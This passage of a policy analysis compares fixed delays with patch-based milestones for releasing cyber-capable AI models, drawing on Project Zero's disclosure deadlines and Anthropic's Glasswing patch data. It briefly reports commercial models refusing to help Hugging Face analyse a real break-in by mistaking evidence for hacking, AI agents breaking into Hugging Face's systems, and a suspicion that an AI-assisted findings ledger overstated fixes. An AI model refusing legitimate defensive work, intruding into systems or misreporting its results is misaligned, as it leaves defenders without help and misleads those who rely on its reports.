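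The direction of this result is more convincing than the number of weeks. The success rates came from GPT-5.1, which Landolt and colleagues gave five expert roles, including malware analyst and compliance officer, and asked in each role to convert benchmark scores into weekly probabilities. The spread across the 150 runs reflects differences among one model's answers in five roles, and is probably narrower than the real uncertainty. Landolt and colleagues also chose the penalty for delay by trying a range of values, rather than estimating it from data. They picked one for which the best window is neither zero nor the maximum, so a lower penalty would give a longer window. The attacker in their game also cannot find a substitute, whereas in Commey's race, finding one ends the head start.

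The game contains only fixed windows, so it does not test a milestone directly. But the doubling from 12 to 24 weeks means the right date depends on how many flaws the model will find, which a developer cannot know in advance. A milestone would adjust to that number without anyone having to guess it. Landolt and colleagues consider at most three flaws, while Mythos Preview reportedly found thousands.

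But the best window also ends well before the defenses are complete. Landolt and colleagues assume that about 11 percent of systems install a patch each week, based on an average repair time of 63 days in the software sector. In a run at the average pace, the patch ships in week ten, and only about a fifth of systems have it by week twelve. A milestone of 95 percent patch coverage would delay the release until about week nineteen. Releasing in week twelve does better in the game because an attacker still needs time to build anything with the new model, and because the game penalises delay. If that is right, a milestone of nearly complete coverage would delay the release too long.

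For weights, though, the attacker's extra time may be short. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-weight GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. This also weakens Commey's assumption that the two sides of the race are independent, since each fix that defenders publish can help attackers.

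### How soon a substitute arrives

The easiest substitute to observe is another developer's open-weight model. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or reverse-engineering a program, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated break-ins, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

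Epoch AI, a research organisation, has a newer figure. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 matched the cyber skills of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Their October figure is higher than AISI's, but it uses a different measure, so it does not show that the lag has grown. The lag across all skills is shorter. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average of four months since January 2026, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months.

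These numbers also depend on when they are measured. Raschka gave a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December, but the same model's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops. Public benchmarks may also understate the gap. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares them with private benchmarks and concludes that they understate it by almost a factor of two, though it adds that poor hosting of open-weight models may exaggerate the gap on private tests.

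All of these lags are much shorter than the 12.6 months that attackers need on average in Commey's baseline. The table applies the same formula with shorter times. Its last row is Commey's example of slow defenders, and in that row only the 11 percent for the fixed year comes from the paper.

| Average time to a substitute | Average time to deploy | Milestone | Fixed delay of 4.8 months | Fixed delay of one year |
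|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 months | 4.8 months | 72% | 54% | 70% |
| 6.5 months | 4.8 months | 58% | 47% | 57% |
| 4 months | 4.8 months | 45% | 40% | 45% |
| 3 months | 24 months | 11% | 9% | 11% |

As substitutes arrive sooner, both rules get worse and the difference between them shrinks. With a four-month lag, defenders lose the race more often than not under every rule in the table, and the choice of rule matters less than speeding up deployment.

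The table still treats the arrival of a substitute as random. If open-weight models follow closed ones with a fairly regular lag, a developer can predict roughly when the head start will end. Suppose the substitute arrives after exactly 6.5 months. Defenders with an average deployment time of 4.8 months then have a 74 percent chance of finishing first, and a fixed delay of 6.5 months gives them that full chance. A milestone cannot improve on that chance, because the substitute is already available after 6.5 months. At most, a milestone allows an earlier release when defenders finish early. This is probably the best argument for a fixed delay in cyber, provided that someone measures the lag for the relevant skill and sets the delay to match.

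A lag only approximates the time an attacker needs, as Commey points out. It can overestimate that time, because stealing a model or buying access through intermediaries may be quicker than waiting for a rival's release. It can also underestimate it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run its Kimi K3 model, so a criminal group could download it in July 2026 and still be unable to use it. Epoch AI's list includes an estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year, which is perhaps the more relevant lag for poorly equipped attackers.

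Substitutes can also be partial. When GLM-5.2 came out, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it probably the best open-weight model for hacking but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI later jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest levels of the test. AISI also warns that its figure of four to seven months does not predict when an open-weight model will match the jump in hacking skill that came with Mythos Preview.

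A test from November 2026 suggests a narrower gap. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which draws on a WIRED report, the evaluation company Vals had models break into simulated company networks. An open-weight DeepSeek model reached 73 percent of the objectives, against 81 percent for an OpenAI model available only to approved customers. In the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network into another's, DeepSeek reached 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's model 27. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model. Defenders should therefore assume that an open-weight substitute already exists for ordinary break-ins, though they may still have some months before one exists for the most difficult attacks. A release rule that names only "cyber capability" would not distinguish between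 these two kinds of attack.

How much a developer gains by waiting also depends largely on how soon other laboratories release similar models. In Commey's model, the rates of separate routes add up. If two rivals each publish comparable models at an expected rate of one a year, and attackers have no other route, then *s* is 2 and a milestone with baseline defenders succeeds 56 percent of the time. If one of the rivals adopts the same milestone and publishes no earlier, *s* falls to 1 and the chance rises to 71 percent. That 15-point gain is nearly as large as the 18 points gained in the baseline by replacing the 0.4-year date with a milestone.

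### Can waiting leave society less prepared?

Both models assume that defenders use the delay well. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, written when Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about four months without a public release, questions this assumption. It warns mainly that an AI company's private systems could get so far ahead of anything outsiders have seen that the public and governments cannot react in time. It argues that wide use teaches people what a model can do and lets more defenders guard against misuse, and that society may be less ready for a big jump in public capability after a long delay than for a series of small steps. It also argues that giving access to only a few selected partners misses most of these benefits.

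The author tentatively concludes that delaying helps prevent misuse in the near term, has an unclear effect over roughly one to five years, and is probably harmful after that. The argument concerns public use of a model rather than publication of its weights. A developer that withholds the weights but sells access to everyone through its own servers still lets the public see what the model can do. The objection therefore applies fully only if the closed deployment is restricted to chosen partners, as it was with Mythos.

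In the race, this claim means that secrecy lowers *m*, the speed of deployment. If restricting access halved that speed in Commey's baseline, a milestone would succeed 57 percent of the time instead of 72, and the average wait would double to 9.6 months. A milestone is more vulnerable to this problem than a fixed delay, because slow defenders prolong the secrecy that slows them down, while a fixed delay ends the secrecy on a known day.

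The limited evidence suggests that restricted access helps the defenders who get it. Landolt and colleagues cite Mozilla, which used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. Mediafax reproduces a summary of a study of 13 large American companies with early access. These companies disclosed about 120 percent more flaws than a comparison group of Chinese technology firms, but only about 40 percent more than a group of large firms from elsewhere. Anthropic chose the 13, so some of the difference may come from the kind of companies it selected. The study also counts disclosed flaws rather than repaired systems.

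Repair is the weaker step. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of critical disclosures in October 2026, which some called "Black October", and cites reports that incident responders were under strain. Lambert reads the strain as a sign that the system is working. But *m* seems unlikely to stay constant when thousands of findings reach the same maintainers at once, and early access can lengthen their queue before it makes anyone safer.

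Waiting hurts defenders who lack access. In Commey's baseline, they find substitutes at a rate of 0.70 a year, compared with 0.95 for well-resourced attackers. After a year of withholding, about 61 percent of those attackers would have a substitute, but only 50 percent of the excluded defenders would. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, faced a similar problem in July 2026, when AI agents broke into its systems. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards mistook the evidence for a hacking attempt, so the company finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that more than 70 companies argued in a letter that month that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. GLM-5.2 had come out only in June and was the strongest open-weight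 model for hacking when AISI tested it, so the incident supports keeping capable open weights available to defenders. But the model still trailed the best closed models by several months, so the incident does not show that a frontier developer must publish its weights immediately.

The worry about sudden jumps counts somewhat against milestones. A developer with a fixed delay publishes each generation in turn, about as fast as it builds them, while one with an unmet milestone may hold back two or three generations and then publish them together once the condition is met. Releases from other laboratories would make the jump smaller, for the same reason they shorten the head start.

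Commey's larger model assigns values to some of these drawbacks, including lost benefits to users and the permanence of a release. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards is the best policy in 43.6 percent of cases, early access for defenders followed by release in 31.3 percent, and permanent closed access in 18.3 percent. Release with minimal restrictions is best in the rest. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey allows. With wider ranges, permanent closed access is best in 32.3 percent of cases, almost tied with immediate safeguarded release. Permanent closed access is also best much more often when there is more opportunistic misuse, rising from 2.5 percent in the quarter of cases with the least misuse to 38.2 percent in the quarter with the most.

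## What do disclosure deadlines for software flaws show?

A fixed delay does almost as well as a milestone if a known date makes defenders work faster. The best evidence on whether it does comes from software security, where researchers have delayed publishing the flaws they find under both kinds of rule. In coordinated disclosure, the vendor (the company or volunteer project that maintains the software) chooses when the researcher publishes the technical details, normally after the patch is released. This is a defense milestone that the defender itself certifies. In deadline disclosure, the researcher publishes by a set day, whether or not a patch exists.

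Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, uses deadlines because its researchers had tried coordinated disclosure for more than a decade and were unimpressed with the results. Many fixes took over six months, and vendors never fixed some of the flaws (Google Project Zero, 2019).

### Why a vendor left to itself patches late

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) explains such delays with a model of two decisions. A public body sets a protected period during which the flaw stays secret, and the vendor decides when to release the patch. Patching sooner costs the vendor more, because it has to take engineers off other work and test in a hurry, but waiting increases users' expected losses, because attackers may find the flaw in the meantime. The vendor pays the full cost of patching quickly but bears only part of users' losses, through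 lost customers and a damaged reputation, so it usually patches later than would be best overall.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a deadline changes this. Suppose a patch that arrives *p* months after the report costs the vendor 9/*p*. Users lose 1 for every month the flaw is secret and unpatched, and the vendor bears a quarter of whatever users lose.

- The total cost to society is 9/*p* + *p*, which is lowest at three months.
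- The vendor considers only 9/*p* + *p*/4, which is lowest at six months.

Now suppose users' losses rise to 16 a month if the details become public before the patch. The vendor's share is then 4 a month, which is enough to make it finish on time for any deadline between one and a half and six months. It will miss a shorter deadline because hurrying that much costs more than being late.

| Deadline | Patch arrives after | Cost of the patch | Users' losses | Total |
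|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 1.5 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 3 months | 3 months | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 month | 1.5 months | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Immediate publication | 1.5 months | 6 | 24 | 30 |

Immediate publication produces the fastest patch and by far the most harm. Waiting indefinitely is much safer, but still worse than a three-month deadline. Arora and colleagues broadly agree that the public body should shorten the protected period to make the vendor act faster, but not eliminate it. They also find that a longer period does not always lead to a better patch.

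### Does disclosure speed up patching?

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang estimated how publishing a flaw changes the chance that a vendor that has not yet patched it will do so at any given moment. They combined flaw records from CERT, a US centre that passes reports to vendors, with records from the security website SecurityFocus. Publication raised the chance of a patch nearly two and a half times. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones.

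If the chance of a patch is constant over time, an increase of that size cuts the average remaining wait by about 60 percent. That is roughly a 2.5-fold speed-up, more than the 1.75-fold speed-up that a fixed delay of 0.4 years needed to match the milestone in Commey's race. But Arora and co-authors measured how vendors react once a flaw is public, while a fixed delay protects defenders only if they speed up before it ends. The result also covers the release of patches, whereas a head start depends on users installing them.

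Faster patches do not necessarily make software better. Landolt and colleagues cite work by Rescorla, who found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws substantially improves software quality. Patches can come faster without improving quality much if software contains so many flaws that attackers can still find plenty after the reported ones are fixed.

### How Project Zero's deadline changed

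Under its original 2014 policy, Project Zero published a flaw's details within 90 days of telling the vendor, whether or not a patch existed, or within seven days if attackers were already using the flaw. Virus Bulletin's *Google relaxes disclosure policy following criticism* (2015) reports that many objected because some patches are complicated, especially for flaws deep in the code. The dispute became heated in January 2015 over flaws in Microsoft's Windows. In one case, Google refused to wait a reported two more days for Microsoft's patch before publishing the details, according to Threatpost's *Google Adds Grace Period to Disclosure Policy*.

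The next month Google added a 14-day grace period for vendors that promised before the deadline to ship a patch within those two weeks. Google (2015) wanted "softer landings" for patches that were only slightly late, and said that its own products would face the same deadlines. The 90-day deadline was a judgment about what vendors could manage, and other organisations chose different limits. HP's Zero Day Initiative gave vendors 120 days, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Updates Controversial Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

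By early 2020, vendors were fixing 97.7 percent of the flaws the team reported within the policy's limits, according to Willis (2020). The team then focused on the time users need to install a patch. In a trial that year, the team switched to something close to a pure fixed delay, publishing on day 90 even if the vendor had patched the flaw much earlier. A vendor could therefore give its users more time to install a patch by finishing it sooner.

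Willis (2021) reports no significant change in how fast vendors developed patches during the trial, and vendors still worried that details would come out before most users had updated. Project Zero therefore added a separate period for installing patches. Under the "90+30" policy, it publishes the details on day 90 unless the vendor has produced a patch by then, in which case it publishes 30 days after the patch. A patch on day 20, for example, leads to publication on day 50. Publication comes by day 120 at the latest, so a vendor that uses the grace period loses some of the installation time.

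This policy combines the two rules. The patch is a milestone that starts a short fixed delay, and day 90 is a backstop date for vendors that have not patched the flaw by then. Project Zero chose starting lengths that most vendors could meet and intended to shorten both periods over time. It expected to move to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but it was still using 90 and 30 in 2025.

Project Zero most recently changed its policy in July 2025, to address a delay that the earlier rules had not (Willis, 2025). A chip maker may fix its driver, for example, but phone users stay exposed until the phone maker adds the fix to an update. Project Zero calls this delay the upstream patch gap. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it now announces which vendor received the report, which product it concerns and when the deadline falls. The announcement contains no technical details and is meant to alert companies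 further down the chain, so that they can prepare to pass the fix on.

### Do the figures show that deadlines work?

As of 29 July 2025, Project Zero counted 2,131 reports with a 90-day deadline. Vendors had fixed 95.5 percent of them in time, and the other 95 had become public without a patch. For the 1,927 reports since the grace period began, the figures are:

- 1,629 fixed within 90 days
- 238 fixed during the grace period
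- 60 published without a patch, which gives a success rate of 96.9 percent

Most of the apparent improvement since the first months of the policy comes from moving the limit by two weeks. Subtracting the later reports from the total leaves 204 early ones, of which 35, or 17 percent, missed the deadline, compared with 3 percent afterwards. But 298 of the later reports, about 15 percent, also took longer than 90 days. Some vendors may have used the extra two weeks only because they were available, so the figures do not prove that vendors failed to speed up.

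Average times are more informative. Schoen (2022) reports that vendors took 52 days on average to patch a flaw in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Only one flaw in 2021 went past its deadline and any grace period. SoS-VO's *Vulnerabilities Found by Google Researchers in 2021 Got Patched on Average* gives averages of 67 days for 2019 and 54 for 2020. The fall in 2020 seems inconsistent with the team's view that the trial had made no significant difference. The trial may have had more effect than the team realised, or vendors may have been getting faster for other reasons. There is no way to tell without data on similar flaws reported to the same vendors with no deadline.

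These averages also don't necessarily reflect extra effort. Google Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline. For these vendors, the deadline partly shifts work away from other flaws, which then wait longer. This matters for a dated release of weights because a model may find thousands of flaws that all become easier to exploit on the same day, and a maintainer cannot prioritize all of them.

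The latest record is less impressive. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 46 reports from 2026 that were at least 90 days old. Vendors had fixed 37 within 90 days and three more during the following two weeks. Six remained unfixed, including five that concerned Google's own Pixel phones and Android system. The two oldest had been open for 231 days. The sample is too small to establish a decline, but it fits poorly with Project Zero's claim that a patch usually arrives soon after a missed deadline.

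The same page has a column for the date when the first known user's device was protected. The entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 flaws fixed in 2026. So even a team that tracks its flaws more openly than most teams do often cannot tell when a fix reached a single user, while a certifier would have to establish when it had reached nearly all users.

### What AI does to the deadline

According to Landolt and colleagues, keeping a flaw secret for a while gives defenders a head start if attackers do not already know about it, the vendor patches it before someone else finds it, and users have time to install the patch before attackers can work out from it how to exploit the flaw. AI makes all three conditions harder to meet. Many people can now use similar models to find the same flaw cheaply. Landolt and colleagues also cite research in which the time needed to turn a patch into an attack fell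 from days or weeks to hours. They did not measure this themselves, but the Firefox tests by Ament and colleagues described earlier are consistent with it.

Project Zero accepted a weaker form of this argument before current models existed. One of its reasons for deadlines was that attackers regularly find or buy the same flaws researchers report. It also treats a public change to source code as roughly equivalent to disclosure, even if nobody labels it a security fix, because skilled attackers study such changes.

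In the simplified version of the Arora model, faster rediscovery increases users' losses for each month a flaw stays secret. If that monthly loss rises from 1 to 4, the best time for a patch falls from three months to one and a half. But maintainers also receive many more reports because of AI, which makes it more expensive to fix any one flaw quickly. If the cost of a patch also quadruples, the best time is three months again. Better tools for writing patches would shorten that time. AI therefore does not clearly make a 90-day deadline too long, but it does make the deadline harder to defend on past experience alone.

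Faster exploitation of patches mainly undermines the 30-day period for installing them. Project Zero keeps its report private during that period, but the patch is already public. An attacker who can reconstruct the flaw from the patch in hours has nearly the whole month to attack users who haven't installed it, so withholding the report protects users only against less capable or less interested attackers.

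Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains why vendors should still release fixes promptly. It models a hacker who must spend effort to find unknown flaws and users who each decide whether an update is worth the trouble of installing. Releasing an update discloses the flaw, so it can be the best policy only if searching takes the hacker little effort. A hacker who would have found the flaw anyway learns little from the update. By that reasoning, AI strengthens the case for publishing patches as soon as they are ready, because it makes searching easier, provided enough users install them. Landolt and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same result. If hackers will attack with or without disclosure, controlling its timing no longer protects defenders much, and the defenders' remaining advantage is having a better model than the attackers. Landolt and colleagues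 therefore argue for delaying the release of the model instead of the disclosure of the flaw.

So far AI has not changed the length of Project Zero's deadline. Every open report on its November 2026 list still has 90 days. The 2025 announcements also cover flaws found by Big Sleep, an AI system from Google DeepMind and Project Zero. Willis justifies the announcements by the upstream patch gap and does not mention faster attacks by AI.

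### How well the analogy fits AI weights

A disclosure deadline puts pressure on one vendor, which can remove the threat by fixing one flaw. If the vendor misses the deadline, Project Zero marks the report "Deadline-Exceeded" next to the vendor's name. Releasing a model's weights affects many organisations, including hospitals, banks, software maintainers and DNA suppliers, and none of them controls the release or can make it safe alone. When a developer's six-month delay ends, thousands of these organisations may still be unprepared, and no single one would be responsible.

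The pressure also depends on how much of the harm falls on the organisation that has to act. In the simplified model, suppose the vendor bears 1 percent of users' losses instead of a quarter. Without a deadline, it takes 30 months to patch, and the total cost to society is about 30. A three-month deadline brings the patch forward to 7.5 months, but users are then exposed to a published flaw for four and a half months, and the total cost rises to about 76. The best deadline in this case is 7.5 months, the shortest the vendor would meet.

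A DNA supplier that fills a dangerous order is close to this case, since it would bear only a tiny part of the harm from an epidemic. A rural hospital would suffer a good deal from an attack on its own systems, but it may lack the staff to prepare. Defenders delay when preparing is hard, just as they do when they would bear little of the harm. Announcing a release date is unlikely to be enough for such defenders, who would need money, help or a legal duty.

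Project Zero's defense of publishing flaws on time, even without a patch, applies poorly to open-weight models. Project Zero argues that publication helps attackers little in the short term, because few flaws are still unpatched at the deadline and each is usually only one part of a working attack. Assembling the rest takes skill and money, and attackers who have both could find another way in. A capable open-weight model can help with any unpatched flaw, and it can do much of the assembly itself. It also remains useful to attackers after defenders have fixed everything it found at first, whereas a published flaw loses most of its value once users install the patch.

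Project Zero has also benefited from repetition. Vendors have seen it enforce the deadline in about two thousand cases, and the team has used the results to revise its policy. An AI developer may release only a few major models a year. Defenders would have little reason to believe the first date it announced, and the developer would have few results to help it judge whether six months was too short.

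Project Zero by default does not share its reports early with other affected organisations, because it has seen early sharing lead to more leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. Similar objections can be made to Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic gave chosen partners early access to Mythos. The parallel is incomplete, though, because those partners got a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, while someone who receives a report early can often do little until the vendor has a fix.

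Dividing the wait into two periods does carry over to open-weight releases. The 2020 trial suggests that defenders given a single deadline are unlikely to leave time for installing fixes, even if they would benefit from doing so. A developer that gives software defenders six months would do better to state how much of that time is for writing fixes and how much is for installing them.

Google has also made exceptions to Project Zero's 90-day deadline, extending it in 10 of 2,103 cases. Four of these were flaws that let attackers take over the modem in Samsung's Exynos chips from the internet, which Google kept private for 136 to 174 days. Spectre and Meltdown, which affected processors from several manufacturers and required changes to operating systems, stayed private for 216 days. These cases are the most like a release of weights, because the possible harm was unusually large or many companies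 had to act together.

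## When could software vulnerabilities count as patched?

A condition such as "critical software patched" could refer to any of several stages. Someone finds a flaw and reports it to the software's maintainer. The maintainer writes and publishes a fix, other companies build it into their own products, and the people who run those products install it. A maintainer can also rewrite the software so that a whole class of flaw can no longer occur. The wait before a model's release can differ by years depending on which stage the condition refers to.

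Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) has a public dashboard with unusually detailed counts of the flaws that Mythos Preview and the company's other models have found in open-source software.

| Stage | Count on 2 November 2026 | Who can count it |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 37,966 candidates, before human review | The developer of the model |
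| Confirmed | 6,009 of the 6,376 that outside firms reviewed | Security firms that reproduce the flaw |
| Reported | 5,087, in 680 projects | The developer and the maintainers |
| Fixed by the maintainer | 629 | Anyone who can read the project's code |
| Installed on most systems | Not counted | Operators, and vendors whose software reports its version |
| Whole class removed | Not counted | Anyone who can read the project's code |

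The counts track fixes only up to publication, but users aren't protected until the fixes are installed. Anthropic notes that a published fix may not be widely installed, and elsewhere attributes much real-world harm to flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices.

### What Glasswing found and what maintainers fixed

Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. On 2 June, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

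The 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software in about a month. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. The update does not give the total number of high- or critical-severity flaws the partners had fixed. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complains that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details. Anthropic says it is withholding them because they would help attackers until users have installed the fixes.

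Mozilla is the clearest success. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, report that the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150. Mozilla writes the browser, employs people to repair it and distributes the updates itself, so it could finish a fix without waiting for anyone else. But the 271 fixes protected users only once they installed the release. The Firefox attacks that Ament and colleagues built with GLM-5.3 exploited the delay between release and installation.

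Open-source projects fixed far less. Openwall (2026), a security mailing-list archive, has a copy of the dashboard's text from 22 May, which allows a comparison with November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of reported | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

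The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled, but the number of unfixed flaws tripled. A certifier who looked only at the share would think patching was improving and miss that maintainers were falling further behind.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes: most reports were still within the 90 days that its policy normally allows before publication, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were already overloaded. By late August, the 90 days had passed for all flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 fixes in the November count were for those flaws, they would cover only 39 percent of them. Vendors fixed more than 95 percent of the flaws in Project Zero's reports on time, but Project Zero reported far fewer flaws, often to large companies.

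The overload looks like the main cause. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, gives a dashboard count of 421 fixes, apparently from an update in late August. By that count, maintainers published about 24 fixes a week before the update and about 21 a week after it, while about 150 reports arrived each week throughout. At the average pace since May, maintainers would need about three and a half more years to fix 95 percent of the flaws already reported, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

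Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some have asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises to try to agree on a sustainable pace with maintainers before sending a project many reports. Companies repairing their own code move much faster. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code and suggests repairs, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Money and staff for maintainers would probably shorten the wait for patches more than another model that finds flaws would.

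### What Anthropic required before widening access

Anthropic made wider access depend on safeguards, never on the number of fixes. In its April announcement, the company said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs of a model like Mythos. On 22 May it said no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards, and on 2 June it repeated that it had yet to develop them.

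One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), safeguards stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure with it or asking about sensitive biological capabilities. Eighteen days before the release, Anthropic had counted 97 fixes for the 1,596 flaws it had reported, so a defense milestone based on patches would have delayed Fable 5.

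This order of events makes sense only while the model stays on Anthropic's servers. The unpatched flaws would matter much more if the company published the weights, because anyone could then remove the safeguards.

Later steps also relied on Anthropic's control over the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run the model in the background and give the user only a defined result, such as a suggested patch. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into one of three access tiers for vetted security professionals.

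### How far the counts can be trusted

Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, compared the dashboard's summary with its ledger, a list of individual findings. The summary showed 421 fixed flaws, but the ledger marked only 202 entries as fixed and marked 245 as withdrawn. Garrity suspects that AI helped to produce the ledger and that people did not check it enough. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but Anthropic published both sets of numbers.

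The total number of flaws is uncertain too. In one case Garrity cites, the maintainer of the download tool curl received five findings from Mythos, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability. The security firms that review Anthropic's findings have confirmed a much higher share overall, 94.2 percent. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers will probably never fix. In November, Anthropic also lowered its total of reported flaws after finding that many were duplicates. A milestone of patching 95 percent of reported flaws cannot be met if more than 5 percent of the reports are false or concern flaws that maintainers decline to fix.

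A rule could count only serious flaws, but people disagree about which flaws are serious. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Maintainers know more about how people use their software, but they also have a reason to rate unfixed flaws lower.

A milestone based on reported flaws would also leave out flaws that the developer knows about but has not reported. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers through that review process. The difference includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers already knew about, but Anthropic says many real flaws remain unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. Other people can find these flaws in the meantime. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic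 reported them, and VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL flaw that another company, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report.

When Anthropic records a finding in the ledger, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the finding's details. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one. A match shows that Anthropic did not rewrite the finding after recording it, but it doesn't show how many machines have the fix.

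### How long installation takes

Landolt and colleagues take their 63-day average repair time from the 2025 vulnerability statistics report of Edgescan, a security company. The figure predates Mythos, and because it is an average for the software sector, it may be far too short for a hospital or a water utility.

Landolt and colleagues also treat the average wait for a patch as the total time, so every system in their game has the patch after 63 days. But if installation proceeds at an even pace, the average wait is half the total time. An average of 63 days would mean that the last system gets the patch on day 126.

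Installation could also slow over time. If every unpatched system has the same chance of installing the patch on any given day, the share still unpatched after *d* days is exp(−*d*/63), and coverage reaches 95 percent after 63 × ln 20, or about 189 days. If a tenth of systems never install the patch, coverage cannot pass 90 percent.

| Assumed rollout | Coverage on day 63 | Day on which coverage reaches 95% |
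|---|---|---|
| Even pace, complete on day 63 (Landolt and colleagues) | 100% | 60 |
| Even pace, average of 63 days | 50% | 120 |
| Constant daily chance, average of 63 days | 63% | 189 |
| The same, but a tenth of systems never install it | 57% | Never |

With the same average, operators could therefore meet the milestone in four months or never meet it. In the game's average-pace run, where the patch ships in week ten, a constant daily chance of patching would delay 95 percent coverage from about week 19 to week 37. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked their conversion from rounds to calendar time against a real rollout.

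An average also leaves out systems that never install a patch, because it normally covers only completed repairs. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws take two weeks to patch on average, but that figure probably leaves out unfinished repairs too, since maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 it had reported. Anthropic also cited faster rollout of patched software, giving the example of a Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times the usual number of patches. The release shows that the vendor is repairing flaws faster, but customers still have to install it.

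For some software, nobody may be able to count the unpatched systems. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices. The flaw would let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed it, so it counts as patched on the dashboard. But the devices still need an update from their manufacturers, and they will not get one if the manufacturer has closed or stopped supporting them.

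### Defenders who cannot use the time

In *Beyond Glasswing* (Lawfare, June 2026), Ee and Kraprayoon argue that hospitals, utilities and port authorities will gain little from a head start unless someone helps them use it. These organisations run critical systems but have long spent too little on security, and they compete for specialists with banks that can pay more. They also cannot install every update immediately, because a bad one can stop essential services, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did worldwide in 2024. Most of these organisations used to escape attention because skilled attackers were scarce, but that may change as AI makes attacks cheaper.

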